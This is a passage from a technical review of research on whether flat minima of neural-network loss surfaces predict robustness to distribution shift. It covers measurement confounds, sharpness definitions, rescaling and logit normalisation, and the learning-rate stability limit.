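# Measurement confounds in studies of loss-landscape sharpness and model robustness

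## The claim that flat minima are robust, and why it is hard to test

Sharpness measures how much a neural network's training loss rises when its weights change slightly. Networks with low sharpness are called flat. Machine learning researchers have long claimed that flat networks are also robust, meaning that they keep more of their accuracy when the data change, for example when photographs are blurred or replaced by sketches. Some studies support the claim and others report the opposite. The claim is hard to test because training settings affect both a network's sharpness and its accuracy on changed data.

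### Training as descent on a surface

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each of ten classes. The output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. The training loss measures how badly the outputs fit a set of labelled examples, on average. With the examples fixed, each choice of weights has one loss value, so the loss forms a surface, with the weights as the horizontal directions and the loss as the height.

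Gradient descent lowers the loss by small steps downhill. The gradient is the direction of steepest increase, and each step moves the weights the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Computing the gradient over all the training data is slow, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random sample called a mini-batch. The batch size is the number of examples in the mini-batch. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives 32 to 512 as the typical range. Smaller batches give noisier estimates. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Examples include plain SGD and Adam, which rescales the step separately for each weight. Practitioners usually also add regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights (weight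 decay) or random alterations of the training images (data augmentation).

Training tends to end near a minimum, a low point of the loss surface, and a large network has many of them. Two runs can reach almost the same training loss at places where the surface has quite different shapes. As the weights move away from a sharp minimum, the loss climbs steeply in at least some directions, whereas near a flat minimum it barely changes.

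*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) gives the classic argument for preferring flat minima. It defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays approximately constant. The argument is based on the number of bits needed to describe the weights. If the network's outputs stay nearly the same anywhere inside a wide box around the weights, each weight can be rounded coarsely, and doubling the box's width in every direction saves one bit per weight. By the principle of minimum description length, a model that takes fewer bits to describe should do better on new data.

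Their experiments were small but the results were clear. On a noisy two-class problem with 200 training points, where no method could get below 9.27% error, ten networks trained to find flat minima came within 0.25 percentage points of that limit, while ten ordinary networks missed it by 1.10 to 1.37 points. The test points came from the same source as the training points, so this gain in accuracy was in-distribution. The description-length argument does not involve a change in the data. Keskar and colleagues revived the idea for deep networks when they linked large batches to sharp minima, and that revival did not depend on a change in the data either.

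### The shifted surface

The argument that flat minima improve robustness as well as ordinary accuracy relies on a geometric picture. The loss surface depends on the data, so changing the data changes the surface. Suppose the new surface has the same shape as the old one but is shifted slightly. The weights have not moved, so they are now a short distance from the minimum. If the minimum is flat, the loss barely increases.

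For a single weight, the loss near a minimum is roughly its lowest value plus ½λd², where d is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. If a data shift moves the loss surface by d = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.01 when λ = 2 and by 1 when λ = 200. With many weights the same formula holds, but λ is the curvature along the direction in which the surface moved. A network could therefore be sharp in a few directions and lose very little if the data shift moves the surface along the others.

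*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) opens with this picture to explain why flatness is intuitively appealing. It then compares sharpness with accuracy across several large sets of models and concludes that the intuition needs rethinking.

The picture assumes that the new surface is the old one moved sideways by a small amount. But blur can destroy the detail that separates a cat from a dog, and then the loss goes up for every choice of weights, which a flat minimum does not prevent.

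### Why a change in inputs is not a small random change in weights

The weakest step is the assumption that changing the inputs acts like perturbing the weights. This is sometimes true in a linear model, where the output is the product w·x of weights and input. If the shift replaces every input x with Bx for some fixed matrix B, then w·(Bx) = (wB)·x, so the model behaves exactly as if its weights had changed from w to wB. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, give a similar derivation for a single training example, but add that it oversimplifies real networks, whose nonlinear layers change how a perturbation travels.

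Even in the linear case, changes to the inputs correspond only loosely to small changes in the weights. Dimming every image by 10% is equivalent to shrinking every weight by 10%, which is a change in one specific direction and not an especially small one. Random noise is harder to express as a weight change, because each image receives its own draw and no single B describes them all. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) draws the same contrast for deliberate attacks, where an attacker alters each example separately, whereas a change in the weights affects the loss on all the examples at once.

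There is a real mathematical link all the same, and it runs through the first layer, where a network multiplies its inputs by weights. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, write the first layer as W₁x and let g be the gradient of the network's output with respect to that product. The gradient with respect to the weights W₁ is then g times x, and the gradient with respect to the input is g times W₁. Both contain g, so one bounds the other:

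input gradient ≤ (size of W₁ ÷ size of x) × first-layer weight gradient

If the network also fits every training example exactly under a squared loss, the average squared weight gradient equals the sum of the curvatures in all directions. A flat minimum therefore limits how sensitive the output is to small changes in the training inputs, provided W₁ is not large and no input is close to zero. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this result for a flatness measure that ignores weight changes that don't affect the network's function.

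This is the best theoretical support for the claim, but it covers less than the claim needs. The bound concerns very small changes at the training inputs, and Ma and Ying need further smoothness assumptions to extend it even to nearby inputs. It doesn't cover a shift as large as the one from photographs of dogs to sketches of them. The bound also shows only that flatness limits sensitivity to input changes, not that sharper networks are more sensitive. *Input and Weight Space Smoothing for Semi-supervised Learning* (2018) describes a toy experiment with three networks of the same structure but different sizes, all with the same decision boundary and hence the same response to any change in the input. The larger networks tolerated worst-case changes to their weights much better, so they were flatter but no more robust to input changes.

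Attempts to derive a guarantee of robustness from flatness have met a related difficulty. Walter and colleagues derived a formula for the radius around each input within which a flat network's loss should stay nearly constant. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a counterexample with three training examples. All three have the same input, but two have one label and the third has the other, so the best a model can do is give the majority label a probability of two thirds. At that minimum, the slopes for the three examples average to zero, but none of them is zero. The formula includes the curvature but omits the slope, so it underestimates how much the loss changes when a single input shifts. Moving one input from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by more than 210 times what the formula allows.

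### What robustness means

In most of this literature, robustness means shifted accuracy, which is accuracy on data that differ from the training distribution. The most common test is CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effect and digital distortion at five levels of severity. The corruptions degrade the images but leave the classes and the task unchanged, which makes the experiment fairly clean.

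Natural shifts are messier. Three common test sets go with ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes:

- ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 of the classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, reported that a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, got 7.9% of ordinary images of those classes wrong and 63.9% of the renditions.
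- ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), has 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), has 7,500 unaltered real-world images. Its makers deleted every image that their ResNet-50 classifiers got right, so it is hard by construction.

Adversarial robustness concerns inputs that someone has deliberately altered, usually by an amount too small to notice, to make the network fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe corruption robustness as average-case performance over disturbances chosen without regard to the classifier, and adversarial robustness as worst-case performance over small disturbances tailored to it. Much of the theory about flatness concerns adversarial robustness, and applying its results to blur or sketches requires further argument.

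Some studies report the shift gap, which is training accuracy minus shifted accuracy, instead of shifted accuracy itself. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, warn that the model with the smallest gap can be less accurate than others on both training and shifted data. The ImageNet-R results show a similar case, with the gap measured from clean test images instead of training data. Adversarial training, which trains on deliberately altered inputs, cut the difference in error between ordinary images and renditions from 56.0 to 43.5 percentage points, but only because error rose more on ordinary images (to 25.1%) than on renditions (from 63.9% to 68.6%).

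### Rank correlation and the shared cause

The usual evidence about flatness is a correlation over a collection of trained models, and the usual statistic is Kendall's τ. It looks at every pair of models and asks whether sharpness and error put them in the same order. Take three models:

| Model | Sharpness | Error on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% |
| B | 20 | 28% |
| C | 30 | 25% |

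B is sharper than A and makes more errors, so that pair agrees. The pair A and C also agrees. The pair B and C disagrees, because C is sharper but makes fewer errors. With two agreements and one disagreement, τ = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. A τ of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. When sharpness is compared with error, a positive τ means that flatter models tend to make fewer errors. The sign flips if accuracy is used instead. The sizes of the differences do not affect τ.

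Now suppose that the experimenter trained A with a learning rate of 0.1, B with 0.03 and C with 0.01. The learning rate may have produced the order in both columns, which would make it a confounder. In a causal diagram, one arrow would run from learning rate to sharpness and another from learning rate to shifted accuracy. The claim being tested is that a third arrow runs from sharpness to shifted accuracy. Even without that arrow, the two can correlate, because both respond to the learning rate. Batch size, optimiser and regularisation can also be confounders. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) uses graphs of this kind for ordinary test performance, with all the training settings in place of the learning rate.

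Ma and Ying's experiments show how easily this happens. They plotted weight gradients against input gradients for many trained networks and found a strong correlation, as their inequality would suggest. They varied the learning rate in some plots and the batch size in others to get different networks, and large learning rates and small batches went with low values of both gradients. The plots would look much the same if these settings affected each gradient through a separate mechanism.

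A confounder can also give the correlation between sharpness and robustness the wrong sign. Andriushchenko and colleagues examined 71 CLIP models, which had been pretrained on a dataset far larger than ImageNet and then fine-tuned on ImageNet by other researchers. Models fine-tuned with higher learning rates tended to make more errors on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, and also to have lower sharpness, so the flatter models looked less robust.

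### Three different claims

Papers on this subject often do not distinguish between three claims: that flatness predicts robustness, that flatness causes it, and that training methods designed to find flat minima improve it.

Prediction needs only a correlation that holds for new models and settings. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and a sharpness measure that reliably identified the more robust of two networks would be useful whatever the reason. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) looks for measures that predict ordinary test performance, and explicitly says it does not try to identify causes. Andriushchenko and colleagues divide the predictive claim into two hypotheses. The strong one is that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, which would leave a causal relation possible. The weak one is that the flattest models generalise well,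 even if some sharp models do too.

The causal claim is that accuracy on shifted data would change if someone altered the sharpness and left everything else alone. This is hard to test because sharpness is computed from the weights, so nobody can set it directly, and changing the weights will usually change the network's behavior in other ways.

The claim about training methods is the easiest to test. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers the loss at a nearby, adversarially perturbed set of weights, and an experimenter can train with and without it and compare the accuracy. But a gain for SAM does not show that flatness caused it. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, augmentation and SAM. The regularised networks were often more robust than the plain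 ones, yet they often sat in sharper minima, even when trained with SAM. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues nearly the opposite about augmentation. It holds that when the altered images densely fill the neighbourhood of the original, they correspond to broad, flat regions of weight space, which leads to robustness. Both papers report that augmentation can help, but they disagree about whether flatness contributes.

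## How the definition and the measurement procedure change the sharpness value

Papers define sharpness with many formulas, and two of them can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders. The value also depends on things that have little to do with the shape of the minimum, such as how large the weights are, how confident the network is and how far the experimenter moves the weights. A training setting that changes one of these will change the measured sharpness, even if every prediction stays the same.

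### Curvature and loss increase

Write w for the full list of weights and L(w) for the training loss. The second derivatives of L form a square table called the Hessian, H. If the weights move in a direction v of length 1, the curvature along that direction is v·Hv. Two numbers commonly summarise the table:

λmax = largest value of v·Hv over all directions v of length 1

trace(H) = H₁₁ + H₂₂ + H₃₃ + …, the sum of the curvatures along every weight

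λmax detects the steepest direction and ignores the others, whereas the trace adds them all up. Suppose one network has curvatures of 10, 0, 0 and 0 in four perpendicular directions, and another has a curvature of 4 in each. By λmax the first network is sharper (10 against 4), but by the trace the second is (16 against 10).

A network with ten million weights has a Hessian H with 10¹⁴ entries, so programs compute the product Hv for chosen directions v and never write out H itself. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate the trace by Hutchinson's method, which averages v·Hv over random v. They estimate λmax by Lanczos iteration, which multiplies by H repeatedly to find the direction of greatest curvature.

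Both numbers describe the surface at a single point. Other measures move the weights by a definite amount, set by a radius ρ, and record the rise in loss:

average-case sharpness = average of L(w + ε) − L(w), where each entry of ε is random with mean zero and standard deviation ρ

worst-case sharpness = largest value of L(w + ε) − L(w) over all ε of length at most ρ

At a minimum of the loss, when ρ is small, average-case sharpness is about ½ρ² × trace(H) and worst-case sharpness is about ½ρ² × λmax. When ρ is larger, both also reflect steep rises in the loss some distance from the minimum, which the second derivatives at the minimum don't capture.

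A radius ρ is hard to interpret without its formula, because ρ means different things in different formulas. One formula caps the total length of ε at ρ. In the other, ε is random and has a length of about ρ√n for n weights. For a ResNet-18 (an image classifier with about 11 million weights), that is more than 3,000 times ρ. Some studies instead cap the change in each weight at ρ.

### Rescaling the weights without changing the network

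All four measures depend on how a network's function is divided among its weights. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this to make minima arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network computes. The smallest example is a network with two weights, f(x) = abx. Take one training example with input 1 and target 1, and a squared loss:

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

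Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum with zero loss. At such a point the second derivative is b² along a and a² along b, and the mixed derivative is 1. The trace is therefore a² + b². The determinant, a²b² − 1, is zero, so the surface has zero curvature in one direction and λmax is also a² + b².

Now multiply a by α and divide b by α. The product ab stays the same, so f gives the same output for every input. But the curvature changes:

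λmax before = a² + b²

λmax after = α²a² + b²/α²

Starting from a = b = 1, setting α = 10 raises λmax from 2 to 100.01. The network is fifty times sharper by this measure, but its accuracy cannot have changed on any data, shifted or not.

The same trick works in most image classifiers because their layers are joined by the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If one layer's weights are multiplied by a positive factor α, the ReLU's output grows by the same factor, and dividing the next layer's weights by α cancels the change. Dinh and colleagues proved that, for any chosen bound, a minimum with some curvature in such a network has an equivalent whose λmax exceeds that bound. In deeper networks, they could make many directions steep at once.

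Worst-case sharpness also fails when layers are rescaled. If the first layer is shrunk until its norm equals ρ, and the next layer is enlarged to compensate, a perturbation of length ρ can set the first layer to zero, and the network then gives the same output for every input. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original definition, the size of the region with nearly constant error, fails because that region extends endlessly along the curve of equivalent weights. Its volume is therefore infinite, and every minimum counts as equally flat.

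Rescaling matters in practice because training settings change the sizes of the weights, even though nobody rescales layers by a factor of ten before measuring sharpness. Weight decay, for example, shrinks weights by design. Two networks that compute similar functions can therefore have quite different λmax for a reason unrelated to robustness.

### Measuring each change relative to the weight

The usual repair is to judge a change in a weight by its size relative to the weight. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, began by combining each layer's Hessian trace with the size of the layer:

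matrix-normalised sharpness = sum over layers of √(squared size of the layer × trace of its part of H)

For f(x) = abx this gives √(a²b²) + √(b²a²) = 2, whatever α is. But the value can still change when the function doesn't, because enlarging the weights into a single neuron and shrinking the weights out of it changes the total size of both layers. The final measure therefore has a separate scale for each row and column of each weight matrix. Its correlation with the generalisation gap (here, the difference between training and ordinary test performance) was 0.91, against 0.71 for the plain trace, among image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels.

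Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, gave the version that most later studies use:

adaptive worst-case sharpness = largest value of L(w + ε) − L(w) over all ε for which the list ε₁/|w₁|, ε₂/|w₂|, … has length at most ρ

The radius now limits proportional changes. In the average-case version, each εᵢ is random with standard deviation ρ|wᵢ|. To see why rescaling has no effect, write the perturbed weights of the small network as a(1 + s) and b(1 + t). Since ab = 1, the loss becomes

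½((1 + s)(1 + t) − 1)²

The perturbed loss does not depend on a, b or α. The radius also allows the same values of s and t for every α, so the largest and average losses do not change with α. In terms of curvature, adaptive sharpness replaces each Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ by |wᵢ|Hᵢⱼ|wⱼ|. For the small network with positive weights, all four entries become 1, and λmax is 2 before and after the rescaling.

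Kwon and colleagues compared the two kinds of sharpness on networks that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). For all the networks together, Kendall's τ between sharpness and the ordinary generalisation gap rose from 0.174 to 0.636. The breakdown by setting is more informative:

| Setting that varied | τ, plain sharpness | τ, adaptive sharpness |
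|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| Learning rate | 0.563 | 0.577 |
| Weight decay | −0.297 | 0.534 |
| Dropout rate | 0.102 | −0.092 |

Almost all the improvement came from networks that differed in weight decay, as one would expect if the main fault of plain sharpness is that it depends on weight size. For dropout, the adaptive measure did slightly worse.

Andriushchenko and colleagues checked that the same cancellation works in newer architectures, including for batch normalisation, layer normalisation, and the query and key weights of a transformer's attention layers, where one matrix can grow while the other shrinks. It is only approximate for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Opazo raised a problem with a change that is not a rescaling. Adding the same vector to every row of a softmax output layer leaves all the probabilities unchanged but alters the sizes of the weights,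 and therefore adaptive sharpness. Dinh and colleagues made the general point that any change in how a model is written as a list of numbers (its parametrisation) can change its curvature, so flatness has a meaning only once the parametrisation is fixed.

### The Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness

Two other measures avoid the rescaling problem by different routes. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, start from the gradient of the loss on each example:

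(Fisher–Rao norm)² = average over examples of (w · gradient of the example's loss)²

The product w · gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when all the weights grow in proportion, so the norm detects sensitivity to the overall scale of the network. In a ReLU network with k layers of weights and no constant terms, growth by a factor 1 + t multiplies the output by (1 + t)ᵏ. For a network with one output, this gives a simple formula:

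(Fisher–Rao norm)² = k² × average of (output × slope of the loss with respect to the output)²

The norm uses only a network's outputs, so two networks with the same depth and the same function always have the same norm. But when a network fits its training data exactly under a squared loss, the slope of the loss is zero at every training example. The norm computed on those data is therefore zero for every network that fits them exactly.

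Relative flatness, from Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, looks at a single layer. Let w₁, w₂, … be the rows of its weight matrix, and let Hₛₜ be the part of the Hessian that involves rows s and t:

relative flatness = sum over all s and t of (wₛ · wₜ) × trace(Hₛₜ)

A large relative flatness means a sharp minimum, despite the name. In the small network, with a as the chosen layer, it equals a² × b² = 1 for every α. In a linear model, a change of inputs can be rewritten as a change of weights, and the derivation applies this identity to the features that enter the layer. Relative flatness therefore measures how fast the loss rises under perturbations of those features.

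The theory assumes that the weights are at a local minimum and that small changes to the features do not change the correct label. Petzka and colleagues tested the second assumption on artificial data by moving two classes closer together. The correlation between relative flatness and the generalisation gap weakened, and it disappeared once nearby points no longer shared a label. They also compared several measures on 110 minima of LeNet5, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Relative flatness correlated best with the ordinary generalisation gap. The Fisher–Rao norm also ignores rescalings that leave the network's outputs unchanged, which removes one source of error, but it correlated worst, below even the plain trace and the size of the weights.

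### Confidence, training loss and logit normalisation

None of these repairs deals with confidence. Consider a classifier with a single weight w > 0 that gives an example the score wx, and suppose that x = 1 and the example belongs to the positive class. The classifier is right for every positive w. The logistic loss and its curvature are

loss = ln(1 + e⁻ʷ)

curvature = p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) is the probability of the correct class

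| Weight w | Loss | Curvature | Adaptive curvature (w² × curvature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 0.166 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.0045 |

Increasing the weight w drives both the loss and the curvature towards zero without changing the classifier's decisions. Adaptive curvature rises at first, because the weight grows faster than the curvature falls, but then it also goes to zero. The loss has no minimum, so gradient descent keeps increasing w for as long as it runs, and a longer run ends at a point that looks flatter.

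Deep classifiers behave the same way. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. As that probability approaches 1, the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to the network's scores approach zero, and the Hessian shrinks with them.

Training loss is a confounder because training time, learning rate and regularisation affect both how low it gets and how accurate the network is on shifted data. For example, weight decay limits the size of the weights, and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, penalises fully confident predictions. Both leave a higher final loss, which raises the measured sharpness. If they also improve accuracy on corrupted images, networks with higher measured sharpness will look more robust, even if the shape of the loss surface has no effect on robustness.

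Mason-Williams and colleagues found that regularised networks were often both sharper and more robust. They measured sharpness by the Fisher–Rao norm, relative flatness and the average loss change under perturbation. All three shrink as a network becomes very confident, so the greater sharpness may reflect lower confidence. The same ambiguity affects one of their smaller experiments, in which they trained networks to separate two rings of points and varied the gap between the rings. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, yet the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness rose as the gap narrowed. They conclude that sharpness reflects how tightly the decision boundary fits between the classes. But all the networks trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data), and a narrower gap probably left them less confident at the end, which alone would raise both measures.

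Logit normalisation is the standard remedy. The logits are the raw scores that a classifier gives to the K classes before turning them into probabilities. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who credit the idea to Tsuzuku and colleagues, divide them by their standard deviation before computing the loss:

normalised logit = logit ÷ √(average over the K classes of (logit − mean logit)²)

The logits 4, 1 and 1 have a standard deviation of √2, and dividing by it gives 2.83, 0.71 and 0.71. The logits 40, 10 and 10, divided by their own standard deviation, give the same numbers. Multiplying the output layer by ten therefore no longer has any effect, and networks with different training losses become easier to compare.

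Normalising the logits can reverse the correlation between sharpness and error. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues computed the correlation τ between average-case adaptive sharpness and error on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings and other renditions. At a radius of 0.05, τ was −0.40 with raw logits, meaning that flatter networks tended to make more errors, and 0.38 with normalised logits, meaning that they tended to make fewer.

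With only two classes, the normalised logits are always 2 apart, so the loss on an example depends only on which class has the larger logit. This removes nearly all the information about the loss surface, so the method needs at least three classes to be useful. Because training minimised the raw loss, the final weights also may not be a minimum of the normalised loss.

### Slope in place of curvature

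Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness mostly measures the gradient. For one weight, with slope g and curvature λ, the largest rise in loss within a radius ρ is about

gρ + ½λρ²

Suppose the slope is g = 0.01, the curvature is λ = 10 and the radius is ρ = 0.001. The slope contributes gρ = 0.00001 to the sharpness value and the curvature contributes λρ²/2 = 0.000005, so two thirds of the value comes from the slope. A second network with a tenth of the curvature (λ = 1) but twice the slope (g = 0.02) would have a higher sharpness value, 0.0000205 against 0.000015. A smaller radius increases the slope's share, because ρ² shrinks faster than ρ. At ρ = 0.0001, the slope accounts for 95% of the first network's value.

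Andriushchenko and colleagues show that the leading term of adaptive worst-case sharpness is the radius ρ times the length of the gradient, with each gradient entry multiplied by the magnitude of its weight. Curvature becomes the leading term only where this rescaled gradient is zero. In average-case sharpness, the slope cancels out, at least for small radii, because a random step is as likely to go uphill as downhill.

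Many published networks are not at a minimum. For example, training on ImageNet usually stops well before the training error reaches zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore kept only networks with at most 1% training error in their CIFAR-10 experiments. This brings the networks closer to a minimum but does not make their training losses equal, since two networks with no training errors can differ greatly in confidence.

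The slope can still contribute to measured sharpness at an exact minimum of the full training loss, because most studies compute worst-case sharpness on small groups of examples and average the results. If the losses of two examples have slopes of +1 and −1 along some weight, the slopes cancel in the full loss, but a separate search within distance ρ for each example finds a rise of about ρ both times. This contribution disappears only if the network fits each example so well that the individual gradients vanish.

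### Other settings that a study has to fix

**Radius.** Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured adaptive worst-case sharpness at several radii ρ, where each weight could change by at most a proportion ρ of its size. The table gives τ between sharpness and error for the networks that passed the 1% threshold; τ is positive where flatter networks made fewer errors. CIFAR-10-C is the corrupted test set.

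| Radius ρ | CIFAR-10, raw logits | CIFAR-10-C, raw logits | CIFAR-10, normalised | CIFAR-10-C, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.36 | −0.42 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.002 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 0.008 | 0.26 | 0.24 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

As the radius grows, the correlation changes from negative to positive with raw logits and from positive to negative with normalised logits. A study that reported only one combination of radius and logit normalisation could therefore support either side of the debate. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that the scale of the perturbation usually matters much more than whether sharpness is measured by the trace or λmax.

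The sharpness value depends on m, the number of examples in each group on which the program searches for the worst perturbation. If all the training data is in one group, a single perturbation has to raise the average loss. If the groups are small, each gets its own worst perturbation, so the average loss is at least as high. Sharpness values computed with different m are therefore not comparable. However, m had little effect on the ranking of models, at least in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where Andriushchenko and colleagues tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 and found the same trends.

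Sharpness depends on whether the loss is computed on plain or augmented images, because the two give different loss surfaces. Measuring each network on the images it trained on therefore compares different surfaces if only some networks were trained with augmentation. Andriushchenko and colleagues used plain training images for every network. When they recomputed average-case adaptive sharpness for the ResNets on augmented images, the pattern hardly changed at small radii but differed more at large ones, where the rank correlation τ between sharpness and ordinary test error fell as low as −0.74.

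A network with batch normalisation has different Hessians in training and test mode. A batch-normalisation layer subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. In training mode it computes both from the current mini-batch, and in test mode it uses averages saved during training. Suppose a weight multiplies the input just before such a layer. In training mode, doubling the weight also doubles the mean and standard deviation, so the output stays the same and the loss is flat along that weight. In test mode the saved values stay fixed, so the output changes and the loss can curve. In training mode the Hessian also depends on which examples share a mini-batch.

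Worst-case sharpness requires a search for the worst perturbation, and a search can only find a lower bound. A poor search makes a network look flatter than it is. The error may also differ between networks, since a step size that suits one loss surface can fail on another. To avoid tuning the step size for each network, Andriushchenko and colleagues used Auto-PGD, a method designed to find adversarial images that halves its step size when progress stalls. They ran it for 20 steps and found no visible difference with 50, 100 or 200. Average-case sharpness needs only enough random samples, not a search, and the team drew 100 samples per group.

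### Two valid definitions that disagree

Careful measurement does not settle which definition to use. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a diagonal linear network, which extends f(x) = abx to many inputs. The model predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, and each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally large, the Hessian at a perfect fit under a squared loss splits into separate two-by-two blocks, one for each input:

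| | uᵢ | vᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| **uᵢ** | vᵢ² | uᵢvᵢ |
| **vᵢ** | uᵢvᵢ | uᵢ² |

As in the small network, each block has one flat direction and one with curvature uᵢ² + vᵢ². The trace is the sum of these curvatures, and λmax is the largest of them. Both change if uᵢ grows and vᵢ shrinks so that their product stays the same.

Now make the perturbations adaptive, in proportion to √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) for uᵢ and √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|) for vᵢ. The curvature of each block becomes 2|uᵢvᵢ|, which is 2|βᵢ|. For small ρ this gives

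average-case adaptive sharpness = ρ² × (|β₁| + |β₂| + …), which is ρ² times the L1 norm of β

worst-case adaptive sharpness = ρ² × (largest |βᵢ|), which is ρ² times the L∞ norm of β

Both depend only on the predictor β, so rescaling cannot affect them. But they measure different properties of it. With the more common scaling, in proportion to |uᵢ| and |vᵢ| themselves, the average case becomes ρ² times the sum of the squared coefficients. Take two predictors with four inputs, and leave out the factor ρ²:

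| Measure | A: β = (3, 0, 0, 0) | B: β = (1, 1, 1, 1) | Flatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case (L1 norm) | 3 | 4 | A |
| Worst case (L∞ norm) | 3 | 1 | B |
| Average case, common scaling (sum of squares) | 9 | 4 | B |

Which ranking predicts ordinary test error depends on the data. If only a few inputs matter, a small L1 norm suggests low test error, because it favours predictors that ignore most inputs. If all inputs matter about equally, a small L∞ norm is the better indicator.

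The derivation has limited scope because the inputs can be exactly uncorrelated in this sense only if there are at least as many examples as inputs. In that case, only one β fits the data perfectly, so there are no solutions to rank. With fewer examples, the L1 formula still holds if the inputs are equally large, but the L∞ formula is no longer exact. These limits make the accompanying experiment important. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 of these networks on a problem with 200 inputs, where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The adaptive trace predicted ordinary test loss better than the plain trace did, with τ around 0.8. The adaptive trace and the adaptive λmax could give opposite rankings of the networks.

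For shifted data, the choice also depends on the shift. If every input moves by up to 0.1, the prediction changes by at most 0.1 times the L1 norm, which is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B. If only one input moves, by 0.4, the prediction changes by at most 0.4 times the L∞ norm, which is 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B. Average-case sharpness identifies the more robust predictor when a small change is spread over all the inputs, and worst-case sharpness identifies it when a large change affects one input.

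## How learning rate, batch size and optimiser determine sharpness

λmax responds more directly to the training settings than the other measures described so far. Gradient descent becomes unstable wherever the curvature is too large for the learning rate, so the learning rate limits how sharp the final network can be. Batch size, momentum and the choice of optimiser change this limit.

### The stability limit

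Take a single weight w with loss ½λw². The minimum is at zero, the curvature is λ and the gradient is λw. One step of gradient descent gives

new w = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means

λ < 2/η

With a learning rate of 0.01 the limit is 200:

| Curvature λ | Factor per step | Distance after 50 steps, starting at 1 |
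|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 198 | −0.98 | 0.36 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 |
| 202 | −1.02 | 2.7 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 117 |

When the factor is negative, the step carries the weight past the minimum. Above 200, the weight lands further from the minimum than it started, and it swings back and forth more widely with each step.

With many weights, a quadratic loss splits into perpendicular directions, each of which behaves like a single weight with its own curvature. Training is therefore stable when the largest curvature, λmax, is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with curvatures of 20 and 1. At a learning rate of 0.09, the limit is 22.2 and descent converges. At 0.11, the limit is 18.2, and the weights diverge along the steep direction but converge along the other.

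### Why λmax ends up at the limit

The 2/η ceiling on sharpness allows a network to finish training far below it. Cohen and colleagues' main finding was that under full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, sharpness usually rises to the ceiling and stays there.

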